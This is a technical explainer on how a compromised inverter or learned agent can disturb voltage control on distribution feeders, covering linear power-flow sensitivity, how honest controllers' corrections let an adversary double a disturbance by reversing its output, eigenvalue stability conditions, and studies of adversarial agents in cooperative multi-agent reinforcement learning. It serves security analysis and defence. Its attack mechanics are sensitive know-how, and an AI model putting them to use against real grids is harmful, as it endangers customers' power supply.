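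Each household also has its own service line to the street cable. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, 2026) includes this line in its version of the matrix, where it adds only to the household's own entry. The neighbours share the path only up to the start of the service line, so a compromised inverter disturbs its own household's voltage somewhat more than theirs.

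### The direct effect on a 16-bus feeder

Ju and Lin used a 12 kV feeder that Zhu and Liu had used earlier. It has a substation and 15 other buses in a single line. Each of the 15 segments has a resistance of 0.466 ohms and a reactance of 0.733 ohms. The inverter at the compromised bus can inject or absorb up to 100 kVAR.

To convert to per unit, one multiplies the reactance by the reactive power and divides by the square of the nominal voltage. For one segment and 100 kVAR, this gives

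0.733 × 100,000 / 12,000² ≈ 0.00051 p.u.

The direct effect on any bus's voltage is this figure times the number of segments that the routes to the bus and to the compromised inverter share. The routes to buses 13 and 14 share 13 segments, so an inverter at bus 14 moves the voltage at bus 13 by 13 × 0.00051, or about 0.0066 p.u. The table compares this inverter with one at bus 3.

| Bus | Change caused from bus 14 (p.u.) | Change caused from bus 3 (p.u.) |
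|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.0041 | 0.0015 |
| 13 | 0.0066 | 0.0015 |
| 14 | 0.0071 | 0.0015 |
| 15 | 0.0071 | 0.0015 |

The inverter at bus 14 moves the voltage at bus 13 by 0.0066 p.u., only 13% of the 0.05 p.u. margin to either limit when voltages are at exactly 1.0 p.u. But a feeder seldom has its full margin, and a drop of that size would take a bus at 0.955 p.u. below the lower limit of 0.95 p.u. In Ju and Lin's test, each bus draws a constant 100 kW and 50 kVAR. By the linear formula, that load alone would pull bus 15 down to about 0.93 p.u., so the feeder needs reactive power from its inverters to stay within limits. In Zhu and Liu's simulation of a full day, with household demand and solar panels at every bus, the end of the feeder also fell below 0.95 p.u. in the evening when the inverters gave no support.

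The size of the voltage change also depends on the inverter's starting output. Ju and Lin measure the direct effect from the middle of the inverter's range, which here is zero. If the inverter had been injecting 100 kVAR and the adversary made it absorb 100 kVAR, bus 13 would fall by 0.013 p.u. An adversary can also use this kind of swing to exploit the honest controllers' responses and double the direct effect.

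### Larger inverters, more inverters and longer lines

The model is linear, so the direct effect grows in proportion to the reactive power. A household inverter is far smaller than 100 kVAR. Zhu and Liu simulate a day with 18 homes at each bus, where every home has 3 kW of panels and an inverter rated 5% higher. The benchmark's solar units are much larger. The table shows how far each would move the voltage at bus 13 if the compromised equipment were at bus 14.

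| Compromised equipment at bus 14 | Reactive power | Change at bus 13 (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|
| One household inverter, at night | 3.15 kVAR | 0.0002 |
| All 18 household inverters, at night | 57 kVAR | 0.0038 |
| Ju and Lin's inverter | 100 kVAR | 0.0066 |
| Benchmark unit with 1 MW of panels, full sun | 530 kVAR | 0.035 |
| The same unit, at night | 960 kVAR | 0.064 |

A single household's inverter can therefore barely change the voltage on a 12 kV feeder, while one large solar unit could use up the entire voltage margin. The damage a study reports from "one compromised agent" depends largely on that agent's rating.

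A household inverter moves its immediate neighbours' voltages more, because the per-unit change is inversely proportional to the square of the line voltage. On a 230 V street cable with a shared reactance of 0.01 ohms, 3.15 kVAR changes the voltage by 0.0006 p.u., about three times the effect of the same inverter through 13 segments of the 12 kV line. For the same reactance and reactive power, voltages on the 24.9 kV Arizona feeder on which Ju and Lin based their second test would move less than a quarter as much as on a 12 kV feeder.

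In the earlier example of a 1 MW unit at full sun, false observations could shift the reactive power by 0.07 MVAR and an action takeover could shift it by 0.93 MVAR. If that unit were at bus 14, then by the figures above, false observations would move the voltage at bus 13 by about 0.005 p.u. and a takeover would move it by about 0.06 p.u.

The direct effects of several compromised inverters add up. If every inverter on the 16-bus feeder changed its reactive power by 100 kVAR in the same direction, the voltage at bus 15 would move by 0.061 p.u. The nine outermost inverters, at buses 7 to 15, would cause just over 0.05 p.u. of that, and the six nearest the substation only 0.011. An operator who can protect only some inverters would therefore limit the voltage change more by protecting those at the far end.

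Doubling the line's length doubles how far a single inverter at the end of the line can move the voltage at its own bus. If every bus has a compromised inverter, doubling the line also doubles the number of inverters, and their total effect at the far end grows almost fourfold. With 30 buses instead of 15, the formula gives a change of 0.24 p.u., which is too large for a linear model to describe.

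### The measured error of the approximation

In *Parameterized Linear Power Flow for High Fidelity Voltage Solutions in Distribution Systems*, Marković and Hodge (2022) compared the linear model with exact power-flow solutions on six test feeders. They first used each feeder's normal load, then scaled it in 30 steps from twice normal consumption to an equally large flow in reverse, as on a feeder with a lot of solar power. The table gives the largest voltage error at any bus.

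| Feeder | Normal load (p.u.) | Up to double, in either direction (p.u.) |
|---|---|---|
| 22-bus | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| 33-bus | 0.0028 | 0.0157 |
| 69-bus | 0.0039 | 0.0225 |
| 85-bus | 0.0066 | 0.0470 |
| 123-bus | 0.0026 | 0.0129 |
| 141-bus | 0.0021 | 0.0107 |

At normal load, the errors are small compared with a margin of 0.05 p.u. But on the 85-bus feeder, the error is as large as the direct effect in Ju and Lin's example, and under heavy load it nearly equals the margin.

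These are errors in the voltage itself, whereas the direct effect is the difference between the voltages with and without the false output. Most of the error is present in both voltages and cancels. Zhu and Liu make a similar point: a change in reactive power has little effect on the losses, so one can treat the losses as constant and use X as the sensitivity around any operating point. A smaller error remains because X strictly describes changes in half the squared voltage. At a bus at 0.93 p.u., the true change is therefore about 7% larger than the formula gives, or 0.0071 p.u. instead of 0.0066.

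X therefore gives a good estimate of how far an attack moves a voltage, but V = Rp + Xq + 1 is less reliable for predicting whether the bus ends up outside its limits. To check the limits, a tester should solve the exact equations, especially if the attack pushes voltages down. Marković and Hodge note that the linear model overestimates voltages, so a bus it places at 0.951 p.u. may be below 0.95 p.u.

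The model's errors were small on a real feeder under ordinary conditions. Russell and colleagues tested it on 1,072 nodes of the Vermont feeder, with 209 homes and 30 solar sites, using load and generation data from 2024. The largest error was 0.005 p.u., which they reduced to 0.0031 p.u. by linearizing the exact equations around the feeder's average load. *Controller- and Communication-Aware Flexibility Margins for Electric Distribution Networks* (2026) reports a largest error of 0.0036 p.u. for disturbances 25% larger than its linear analysis had certified as safe. But at exactly the certified size, 12 of the 212 disturbances broke a limit when the researchers solved the exact equations.

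The model can fail completely far outside normal conditions. *Power Distribution Network Reconfiguration for Distributed Generation Maximization* (2024) used it to find how much generation a 33-bus feeder could take. The model's predicted voltages were very different from those in the exact calculation, and in a more extreme case the exact calculation did not converge.

### Feeders that need a different model

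**Unbalanced phases.** Most feeders carry power on three wires, or phases, and homes usually connect to just one. Current in one wire induces a voltage in the others, so reactive power on one phase also shifts the voltages on the other two. A single-phase X omits this coupling, which can be strong. *Three-phase model of unbalanced distribution networks with DERs* (2026) calculates negative losses on one phase of some lines, because power passes between phases. The method still works if engineers use a larger matrix with entries for every pair of phases. *A Linearized Power Flow Model for Optimization in Unbalanced Distribution Systems* (2016) derives one by also assuming that the ratios between the phase voltages stay constant. On an unbalanced 13-node feeder, *Optimal Voltage Phasor Regulation for Switching Actions in Unbalanced Distribution Systems* (2018) found that a three-phase linear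 model kept the voltage error below 0.5% at the substation's rated power.

**Tap changers and capacitor banks.** A tap changer adjusts a transformer's turns ratio in steps to keep the voltage near a target, and a capacitor bank switches blocks of reactive power on or off. Both cause sudden jumps that a fixed matrix cannot represent, so researchers often omit or simplify these devices. Ju and Lin treat capacitor banks as part of the load and leave two voltage regulators out of their second test, and Zhu and Liu remove four from theirs. Russell and colleagues instead treat a tap-changing regulator as a point of fixed voltage, so the shared path starts at the regulator rather than the substation. That is reasonable once the regulator has acted. In the minutes before it does, a disturbance beyond it also affects the buses on the substation side. The disturbance might also trigger an extra tap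 change, which would change the voltage at every bus beyond the regulator.

**Meshed networks.** In a network with loops, power can reach a bus by several routes, so there is no single shared path. Zhu and Liu show that the linear relation still holds, but computing X requires inverting a matrix built from all the line reactances. They added two lines near the end of the 16-bus feeder, from bus 12 to 14 and from bus 13 to 15. If these have the same reactance as the other segments, the direct effect of bus 14 on bus 13 falls only from 0.0066 to 0.0063 p.u., because the first 12 segments are still the only route to the substation.

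In an islanded microgrid, the line equations alone don't determine the direct effect of an inverter's reactive power on voltages, because they give only the differences between voltages. On a feeder connected to a substation, the substation sets the level, and the model holds its voltage at 1 p.u. Pantazis and colleagues instead let the voltage at the head of the feeder drift within a set bound, which shifts every bus together. In an islanded microgrid, the level depends on the inverters' own control rules, so there is no equivalent of the 0.0066 p.u. figure for the 16-bus feeder.

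## How the other controllers' responses enlarge or reduce the disturbance

When a compromised inverter changes the voltages in a network, each honest controller measures its own voltage and adjusts its reactive power to bring that voltage back to nominal. The total disturbance at a bus is the sum of the direct effect and the effect of these responses. Ju and Lin worked out this sum for controllers that do not learn. The responses cancel a steady disturbance, but they also let an adversary cause a voltage error twice as large as the direct effect.

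### Why a reversal doubles the disturbance

In Ju and Lin's model, each honest inverter corrects its reactive power a little at every time step:

qᵢ(t+1) = qᵢ(t) − dᵢ·(Vᵢ(t) − 1)

An incremental controller lowers the inverter's reactive power when the voltage is too high and raises it when the voltage is too low. The step size dᵢ sets how strongly it reacts. The controller keeps adjusting until the voltage is exactly 1 p.u. or the inverter reaches its limit, whereas a droop curve assigns one output to each voltage and so tolerates a lasting error.

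Suppose the compromised inverter moves from the middle of its range to the maximum, a change of h, and stays there. The voltage at an honest bus rises by X_ba·h, the direct effect, where X_ba is the sensitivity of that bus to the compromised inverter. The honest inverters then absorb reactive power until their voltages are back at 1 p.u. Their combined effect at the bus is then −X_ba·h, which cancels the direct effect.

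If the compromised inverter now swings to its minimum, its own contribution becomes −X_ba·h as well. The honest inverters are still making the correction that suited the previous voltage, so for one time step the two contributions add:

−X_ba·h − X_ba·h = −2·X_ba·h

On the 16-bus feeder, with the compromised inverter at bus 14, the voltage at bus 13 goes through these stages:

| Stage | Compromised inverter's contribution (p.u.) | Honest inverters' contribution (p.u.) | Total error (p.u.) |
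|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised inverter starts injecting | +0.0066 | 0 | +0.0066 |
| Honest inverters have corrected | +0.0066 | −0.0066 | 0 |
| Compromised inverter reverses | −0.0066 | −0.0066 | −0.0132 |
| Honest inverters have corrected again | −0.0066 | +0.0066 | 0 |

The amplification factor is the worst voltage error at an honest bus divided by the largest direct effect there, and here it is 2. The honest inverters cause this doubling by correcting the voltage, without adding any power of their own choosing. Without them, the compromised inverter's two extremes would put the bus equally far above and below its nominal voltage. Once they bring the voltage back to nominal at one extreme, a move to the other produces an error from the compromised inverter's full range. The peak error is therefore X_ba times that range, which Ju and Lin use as their estimate of the greatest damage.

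The adversary doesn't need a map of the feeder to do this, because the honest inverters cancel the disturbance at every honest bus in any layout. If several inverters are compromised, their doubled effects add up. The peak lasts until the honest inverters next act, which takes up to three minutes in the Active Voltage Control benchmark.

### Ju and Lin's simulations

Ju and Lin checked the result on the 16-bus feeder by placing the compromised inverter at every bus except 13 in turn and recording the voltage at bus 13. They put no limit on the honest inverters' reactive power. The peak was twice the direct effect wherever they placed the compromised inverter. They also calculated the most damaging sequence of outputs available to an adversary who knows the whole feeder, which did only slightly more harm.

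Real inverters have limits, so Ju and Lin ran a further test on a 34-node feeder in which every inverter had a restricted range. They picked three compromised buses and one target bus at random, and gave each bus a random solar output of up to 1,600 kW. In most cases, the peak was still twice the direct effect. The limits reduced the peak in at most 2% of cases, and none of the plotted ratios of peak to direct effect is below 1.7.

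These limits were loose, at least near the substation. Ju and Lin had chosen the ranges so that the inverters could keep voltages within 10% of nominal at any solar output. Inverters at the two buses closest to the substation could adjust their reactive power by about 30 and 18 MVAR above or below the midpoints of their ranges, while the compromised inverter in the 16-bus test could adjust its own by only 0.1 MVAR. The limits should matter more often on a feeder where the uncompromised inverters have little spare capacity.

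Tighter limits on the honest inverters would lower the peak error after a disturbance reverses, but would leave more of a steady disturbance uncorrected. More capacity would have the opposite effects. If the honest inverters can cancel only a fraction f of the direct effect, a steady disturbance leaves an error of 1 − f times the direct effect, and a reversal produces a peak of 1 + f times it. At f = 0.7, 30% of the steady disturbance remains, and the peak after a reversal is 1.7 times the direct effect.

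### One honest inverter and its loop gain

The calculation below shows how much the size of the disturbance on a feeder with one honest inverter depends on how strongly that inverter responds. It is an illustration and does not come from a published study.

The loop gain, g = d·x, is the share of a voltage error that the honest bus's inverter removes in one step, where x is the sensitivity of the bus voltage to the inverter's reactive power and d is the inverter's step size. At g = 0.5, the inverter removes half the error. At g = 1.5, it overshoots and leaves an error half as large on the other side of nominal. Above g = 2, each overshoot is larger than the previous error, so the voltage is unstable.

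Let v be the voltage error at the honest bus, m the largest direct effect there, and a the compromised inverter's output on a scale from −1 to 1. Combining the control rule with the linear voltage formula gives

v(t+1) = (1 − g)·v(t) + m·(a(t+1) − a(t))

Only changes in the compromised inverter's output disturb the voltage, and an old disturbance shrinks by the factor 1 − g at every step. To find the worst possible error, one adds up the most that each output, present and past, can contribute to the voltage now. The present output contributes at most m. The output k steps ago contributes at most m·g·|1 − g|ᵏ⁻¹. Dividing the total by m gives the amplification factor:

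1 + g·(1 + |1 − g| + |1 − g|² + …) = 1 + g / (1 − |1 − g|)

When the gain g is at most 1, this equals 2. When g is between 1 and 2, it equals 2/(2 − g), because the inverter's overshoots can add to the adversary's changes.

Many policies set reactive power directly from the latest measured voltage, as droop control does: q(t+1) = −k·(V(t) − 1). The loop gain is then g = k·x, and the error follows

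v(t+1) = m·a(t+1) − g·v(t)

The same method gives an amplification factor of 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) when g is below 1. A steady disturbance leaves an error of 1/(1 + g) times its direct effect.

| Loop gain g | Incremental control: worst peak | Direct control: worst peak | Direct control: error left by a steady disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
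| 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 4 | unstable | – |
| 1.8 | 10 | unstable | – |

The table gives all errors as multiples of the direct effect. Under incremental control, raising the gain towards 1 does not increase the peak error and makes the disturbance fade faster. An error takes 22 steps to shrink by 90% at g = 0.1, and four steps at g = 0.5. Under direct control, a higher gain leaves a smaller steady error but allows a larger peak. A direct controller with g below 0.5 amplifies less than any incremental one.

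The benchmark's design doesn't settle which formula applies to its agents. They set their reactive power directly, which suggests that the direct-control columns apply. But each agent also observes its unit's present reactive output, so its network could learn to add a correction to that output, which is incremental control. Testers would have to measure how a trained agent responds.

### Why a takeover cannot make the honest controllers unstable

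With many honest inverters, a correction at one bus also changes the voltage at others, so the feeder has several loop gains. These are the eigenvalues of DX, where D is the diagonal matrix of the inverters' step sizes and X is the sensitivity matrix. Each eigenvalue λ corresponds to a pattern of voltage errors across the feeder. One round of corrections multiplies that pattern by 1 − λ, just as it multiplies a single error by 1 − g. Any set of errors is a mixture of these patterns, so the voltages settle if every eigenvalue is between 0 and 2. Zhu and Liu had already established this condition for a feeder without an adversary.

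A takeover changes the feeder's controls because the compromised inverter stops correcting its voltage. Ju and Lin proved that if the largest eigenvalue of DX is below 2 for the whole system, no set of compromised buses can make the remaining honest controllers unstable, so an operator doesn't have to test each possible set separately. Under the same condition, the voltage errors stay bounded as long as the adversary's outputs stay within their range, even if the adversary chooses each output in response to the voltages.

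The proof uses Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which applies to symmetric matrices. DX is not usually symmetric, but multiplying X by the square root of D on both sides gives a symmetric matrix with the same eigenvalues, all positive. The largest eigenvalue is the greatest factor by which this matrix can stretch any pattern of errors. Removing the compromised buses deletes their rows and columns. The smaller matrix acts only on patterns that are zero at those buses and drops the full matrix's output there. Neither change can increase the greatest stretch, so the largest eigenvalue cannot rise. The theorem also ensures that the smallest eigenvalue cannot fall, so all the eigenvalues stay between 0 and 2.

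The earlier feeder with one fork provides an example. Suppose each of its three inverters has a step size of 20.

| Compromised bus | Largest eigenvalue for the honest inverters |
|---|---|
| None | 1.52 |
| Bus 1 | 1.25 |
| Bus 2 | 0.91 |
| Bus 3 | 1.20 |

Every takeover moves the uncompromised inverters further from instability, because the compromised inverter no longer takes part in the correction. All the inverters on a feeder push voltages in the same direction when they inject reactive power, so a feeder is most likely to overshoot when all of them are correcting at once.

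The eigenvalues also help explain Ju and Lin's simulations. On the 16-bus feeder, the largest eigenvalue of DX reaches 2 at a step size of 40.3, and the simulated feeder became unstable above that step size. Ju and Lin used a step size of 15, which gives an eigenvalue of 0.74. They report that the worst-case damage was not very sensitive to the step size below about 20, where the eigenvalue is 0.99. This matches the calculation for one honest inverter, where the amplification factor stays at 2 until the loop gain passes 1.

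However, a stable feeder can still amplify disturbances. A feeder with a largest eigenvalue of 1.8 is stable, but an uncompromised inverter with that loop gain could amplify a disturbance tenfold. Pantazis and colleagues found a related problem when they analysed droop control under attack. Customers' voltages may leave the safe range even if the reactive power that the controllers request stays within a safe set, because a falsified command changes the voltage directly. They therefore check the voltage limits separately.

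### Neural policies that use only their own voltage

A neural policy's loop gain varies with its slope, whereas an inverter with a fixed step size has the same loop gain at every voltage. A disturbance can therefore push the feeder into a voltage range where the policy is steep and its loop gain is high. For example, if a benchmark unit with 1 MW of panels is placed at bus 14 of the 16-bus feeder, going from full absorption to full injection in full sun changes its reactive power by 1.06 MVAR and its own voltage by about 0.076 p.u. If the policy makes that change over a 0.01 p.u. range of measured voltage, its loop gain is about 7.5. A direct controller is unstable at a loop gain of 1 or more, so this inverter could swing back and forth between its limits even without an adversary. It would have to spread the change over more than 0.076 p.u. to be stable.

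*Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that rules this out for incremental policies. Each policy uses only the voltage at its own bus to decide how fast to change its reactive power. Let D now hold the slopes of the policies and ΔT be the time between actions. The voltages return to within their limits after any disturbance if every slope has the correcting sign and the largest eigenvalue of ΔT·DX is below 2 at every voltage outside the limits.

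This is Zhu and Liu's condition with slopes in place of step sizes. The interlacing argument works for any positive slopes, so if a set of local neural policies meets the condition, the uncompromised ones still meet it after a takeover. Feng and colleagues' main theorem covers recovery after a disturbance ends. They add that a somewhat stricter version of the condition can also keep the errors bounded while disturbances continue, which is the case that matters during an attack.

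Feng and colleagues enforce the correcting sign through the design of the network. Its only input is the voltage, and its weights are constrained so that a higher voltage never raises the output, which makes the policy monotone. The design does not enforce the upper limit on the slope. For that, they rely on inverters acting quickly, and they checked the condition after training. On one 13-bus feeder, it held as long as the inverters acted at least 0.82 times per second. At the benchmark's much slower pace, the same policies would need slopes about 150 times gentler to meet the condition.

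Feng and colleagues compared their monotone policies with an unconstrained version of the same learning algorithm, DDPG, and with the best linear controller. Each test had 500 scenarios in which voltages started 5% to 15% away from nominal. A policy failed if any controlled bus was still outside its limits at the end.

| Feeder | Unconstrained policy: scenarios failed | Monotone policy: scenarios failed | Monotone policy: average steps to recover | Linear controller: average steps to recover |
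|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-bus, single-phase | about 4% | 0% | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 123-bus, single-phase | about 63% | 0% | 32.4 | 41.3 |
| 13-bus, three-phase | about 66% | 0% | 14.6 | 19.8 |
| 123-bus, three-phase | 57% | 0% | 12.7 | 18.2 |

These tests had no adversary, so the failures came from the learned policies alone. Where an unconstrained policy is unstable, no amplification factor exists, because even a tiny disturbance grows until the inverters reach their limits. When the unconstrained policy did recover, it was usually faster than the constrained one, taking 2.3 steps on the single-phase 13-bus feeder, though these may have been the easier scenarios.

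Feng and colleagues' policies also do nothing while the voltage is within its limits, so the factor of two does not always apply. On a feeder near 1.0 p.u., they do not respond to a direct effect of 0.0066 p.u., and the amplification factor is 1. The factor returns to two when the honest inverters are already working at the edge of the band. Suppose they are holding a heavily loaded bus at 0.95 p.u. while the compromised inverter injects its maximum. When that inverter reverses, the feeder loses its full range of support at once, and the bus drops to about 0.937 p.u.

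Another way to guarantee stability is to limit the slope. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) gives each bus its own limit, chosen to leave the policies as much freedom as possible. The average cost with these individual limits was about 5% lower than with one limit for all buses and 18% lower than with linear control.

Such limits matter even more if controllers keep learning in service. In *Decentralized Gain Learning for Voltage Control via Local Trajectory Convolution*, each inverter regularly updates its step size using the recent voltages at its own bus. A compromised inverter can influence its neighbours' voltages, so it could shift their step sizes, but the method keeps every step size between preset bounds. If the upper bounds meet the eigenvalue condition, no change within the bounds can make the honest inverters unstable.

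### Policies that read their neighbours' voltages

Ju and Lin's proof assumes that each controller responds only to its own voltage. Many learned agents use more information than that, which can improve control. In *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for 13 solar units on a 49-bus model of a university campus network. When every controller could read the voltages at all 13 units, a combined measure of voltage errors and power losses was 9% lower than when each read only its own. Random measurement errors of up to 1% barely changed the results.

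Yuan and colleagues also proved that such controllers can be stable without being monotone at each bus, as long as they are monotone collectively. One controller may respond wrongly to its own voltage if the others compensate. They describe the permitted violations as budgets that must balance across the network. This looser condition gives the designer useful freedom when no controller is compromised. But Yuan and colleagues did not test a compromised controller, and an attacker can remove the compensation by taking over the controller that provides it.

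A small example, again an illustration rather than a published result, shows what can go wrong. Two inverters sit on separate branches that share most of their route to the substation. In convenient units, one unit of reactive power moves the voltage by 1 at the inverter's own bus and by 0.8 at the other's. With v₁ and v₂ as the voltage errors, the two controllers change their outputs at each step by

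Δq₁ = −0.2·v₁ + 0.4·v₂

Δq₂ = 0.4·v₁ − 1.0·v₂

Controller 1 corrects its own voltage weakly and reduces that correction when its neighbour's voltage is high, relying on controller 2 to respond strongly. The two controllers are collectively monotone, and every voltage error decays.

Now suppose an adversary takes over inverter 2 and merely holds its output constant. If the output of inverter 1 is one unit too high, its own voltage is too high by 1 and its neighbour's by 0.8. Controller 1 then changes its output by −0.2 + 0.32 = +0.12, so the error grows by 12% per step, doubling about every six steps until the inverter reaches its limit. This happens even though controller 1 receives only true measurements and the adversary does nothing that looks aggressive. Yuan and colleagues use a slightly different update rule, which moves each output part of the way towards a target. Gains ten times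 as large produce the same runaway under that rule, even though the two controllers together are stable when the steps are small enough.

The stability guarantee therefore doesn't automatically cover the benchmark's agents, which receive the voltages of their whole region. Testers would have to check the uncompromised agents separately for each possible set of compromised ones. This is manageable if only one agent is compromised, since even the largest network has 38 agents and needs 38 checks. But that network has 703 possible pairs, and hundreds of billions of possible sets if any number of agents may be compromised. Each check must also cover many operating conditions, because the slopes of neural policies vary with them.

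### An adversary that learns to exploit the response

Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues asked in *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs* (2022) whether an adversary could discover the honest controllers' weakness without being told about it. They simulated a medium-voltage test grid from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. The adversary controlled the inverters at three buses, and honest controllers at six other buses followed Ju and Lin's incremental rule, with the same step size of 15.

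Veith and colleagues first used a scripted adversary based on Ju and Lin's analysis. On an otherwise unchanging grid, it made the honest controllers oscillate, and the second voltage peak was higher than the first. The attack still worked when they added real weather data and varying demand, which they had thought might overwhelm its effect. In July, voltages exceeded 1.25 p.u., and after two or three oscillations the simulator could no longer solve the power-flow equations. The honest controllers overshot their targets because their commands were relative to each inverter's current maximum. In the calculation for one honest inverter, overshooting corresponds to a loop gain above 1, at which the amplification factor exceeds 2.

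In the last experiment, the adversary was a reinforcement learning agent that knew neither the grid's layout nor the honest controllers' rule. It could measure voltages only at its own buses and was rewarded for pushing those voltages away from nominal. It learned to make the honest controllers oscillate, even though it was not specifically rewarded for oscillation and was penalized whenever the voltage passed near 1.0 p.u. It produced only overvoltage, which Veith and colleagues attribute to the reward and to a grid that already tended towards high voltages.

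The experiment is good evidence that an adversary can find this weakness by trial and error, at least in a simulator where failed attempts have no consequences. It is much weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Veith and colleagues deliberately gave each solar plant a capacity of about 50 MVA, roughly 500 times the 100 kVAR of Ju and Lin's compromised inverter, so that the effect would appear quickly. None of their experiments held the honest controllers' outputs fixed, so the direct effect of three such plants cannot be separated from the amplification. Their simulation also left out grid codes, the technical rules that connected plants must obey. They expect a real operator to disconnect the attacking plants after the first oscillation, and they rate the threat to real power systems as low.

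## How cooperative training makes agents depend on one another

In the last two-inverter example, Controller 1 ran away because a designer had chosen gains that suited a partner which then stopped correcting. Joint training can produce the same kind of dependence without anyone choosing it, because each agent's policy adapts to the teammates it trains with. The wires still carry the disturbance from a compromised inverter, but how the honest agents respond depends on what they learned.

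Most of the evidence on this dependence comes from computer games and robots rather than voltage control. It is good evidence that trained teams can depend heavily on each member, but it doesn't show how far the same is true of inverters.

### Situations that training never produced

When a neural network receives observations very different from those in its training, called off-distribution observations, its output is an untested extrapolation. In centralized training, all the agents improve together, so each one learns mostly from episodes in which its teammates act competently. The agents act almost at random early on, but later updates can overwrite what they learned then. Random mistakes by every agent also look different from one agent consistently working against an otherwise competent team.

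An adversary can therefore create off-distribution observations without falsifying any measurement. The compromised agent acts, its actions change the environment, and the honest agents observe the result correctly. Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the weakness to the way these algorithms split up a team's behaviour. With decentralized execution, the probability of a joint action is a product of separate policies:

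π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o₁) · π₂(a₂ | o₂) · π₃(a₃ | o₃) · …

Nothing in this product lets agent 1 judge whether agent 2 is behaving normally. Agent 2's behaviour affects agent 1 only by changing o₁, and agent 1 responds with whatever its network produces for that observation.

### Learning to leave work to others

A shared reward can also train an agent to do nothing. In a made-up case that uses the Active Voltage Control benchmark's penalty on reactive power, the voltage at the bus at the end of a feeder is 0.02 p.u. too high. Inverter A, at that bus, lowers its voltage by 0.04 p.u. for each MVAR it absorbs. Inverter B, nearer the substation, lowers the same bus's voltage by 0.03 p.u. per MVAR. A alone would need to absorb 0.5 MVAR to correct the voltage, and B alone 0.67. If we ignore the other buses, the reward is highest when A absorbs all the reactive power, because any contribution from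 B raises the total needed. Training therefore pushes B towards doing nothing.

Now suppose an adversary takes over A and makes it inject 0.5 MVAR, leaving the end bus voltage 0.04 p.u. too high. If B is a benchmark unit with 1 MW of panels in full sun, it can absorb about 0.53 MVAR, which would reduce the error to 0.024 p.u. If B has learned to stay idle and does so, the error remains 0.04 p.u. A simple droop controller in B's place would have reduced it, provided that B's own voltage was above the droop threshold. B's inaction does not amplify the disturbance, since A's change alone causes the full 0.04 p.u. error.

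The benchmark penalises reactive power in proportion to the amount, which favours giving the whole job of controlling voltage to the most effective inverter. A penalty on the square of each inverter's output would favour sharing the job, so B would have practised it during training.

### Small teams with one compromised member

Liu and colleagues took over one agent in three simulated games, none of which involves a power grid. In the first, three agents must each cover a different landmark. In the second, two agents try to hide from an opponent which of two landmarks is the target. The third is a StarCraft II battle between two teams of three marines. They trained the agents with MADDPG in the first two games and with QMIX in the third. QMIX learns a score for each agent's possible actions and combines the scores into an estimate for the team. The honest agents' policies stayed fixed throughout.

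The adversary replaced the compromised agent's action in anywhere from 0% to 100% of time steps. The table shows the results when the adversary knew every agent's policy and replaced actions when the compromised agent's own policy most strongly preferred one action.

| Task | Measure | No attack | 25% of steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | Landmarks occupied | 1.61 | 1.31 | 0.56 |
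| Hiding the target | Distance to target | 0.163 | 0.418 | 0.688 |
| StarCraft II | Games won | 95.5% | 18% | 0% |

At full control, this method cut the team's reward by about 33% in the landmark task, 85% to 87% in the hiding task, and 84% to 89.6% in StarCraft. The ranges cover adversaries with and without access to the policies, and access made little difference.

Some loss is unavoidable when a team of three loses a member. In the landmark task, if each agent accounted for a third of the 1.61 landmarks covered, the two honest agents should still have covered about 1.07. They covered 0.56, which suggests that they did worse as well. Liu and colleagues show how this could happen. In one replay, the compromised agent left a landmark just as a teammate was about to reach one, and the teammate stopped between two empty landmarks for the rest of the episode. In the hiding game, a compromised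 agent abandoned its post and its partner carried on as before. Both teammates' behaviour loses reward, but only the first case is a candidate for amplification, because the partner in the hiding game did not respond to the compromised agent.

The mechanism is less certain than the study's title implies. The study has no comparison without the third agent, which would separate the loss of that agent's contribution from any confusion it caused. It also does not measure how far the honest agents' observations had moved from those in training. "Off distribution" is a plausible explanation of the results, and the replays are consistent with it.

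### A larger team

Experiments with teams of two or three make one agent look more important than it would be in a larger team. The benchmark's networks have between 6 and 38 inverters. The closest result from a game is in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which trained a "traitor" in a StarCraft team of eleven marines. The traitor could not see the other agents' observations. Teams trained with QMIX and MAPPO won all their games against eleven computer-controlled marines when there was no traitor, but with one, the QMIX team won 2 of 32 games and the MAPPO team won none.

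Being outnumbered eleven to ten does not seem to explain this, because the trained agents were much better than their opponents. In normal games, the QMIX team killed all eleven opponents and lost only two of its own. Lanchester's square law, a standard rough model of battles, makes a side's strength proportional to the fighting value of each unit times the square of the number of units. Fitting it to the normal games gives the trained marines about three times the fighting value of the opposing ones under QMIX and a little over twice under MAPPO. By that estimate, ten of them should still have beaten eleven opponents, with about seven or eight survivors. Instead they killed an average of 4.8 opponents under QMIX and 6.3 under MAPPO before losing.

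A collapse of that size is hard to explain by the loss of one marine, so the traitor probably did more than withhold its own fire. The calculation is crude, however, and the game is a poor model of a distribution feeder.

### Steering teammates with ordinary actions

A compromised agent can also exploit the responses that make teamwork possible. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained one agent to push its teammates towards choices that were bad for the team. The teammates used fixed policies trained with MAPPO. The adversary could not access those policies' weights or alter what the teammates observed.

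This kind of influence is hard to measure because when two agents' actions are strongly related, either one may be responding to the other. Li and colleagues found that a two-way measure of dependence rewarded the adversary for adapting to its teammates, so it appeared influential but did little harm. They used a one-way measure instead. The same problem would arise among inverters, and shared sunlight would add to it, because solar units on one street have related outputs even if no agent affects another.

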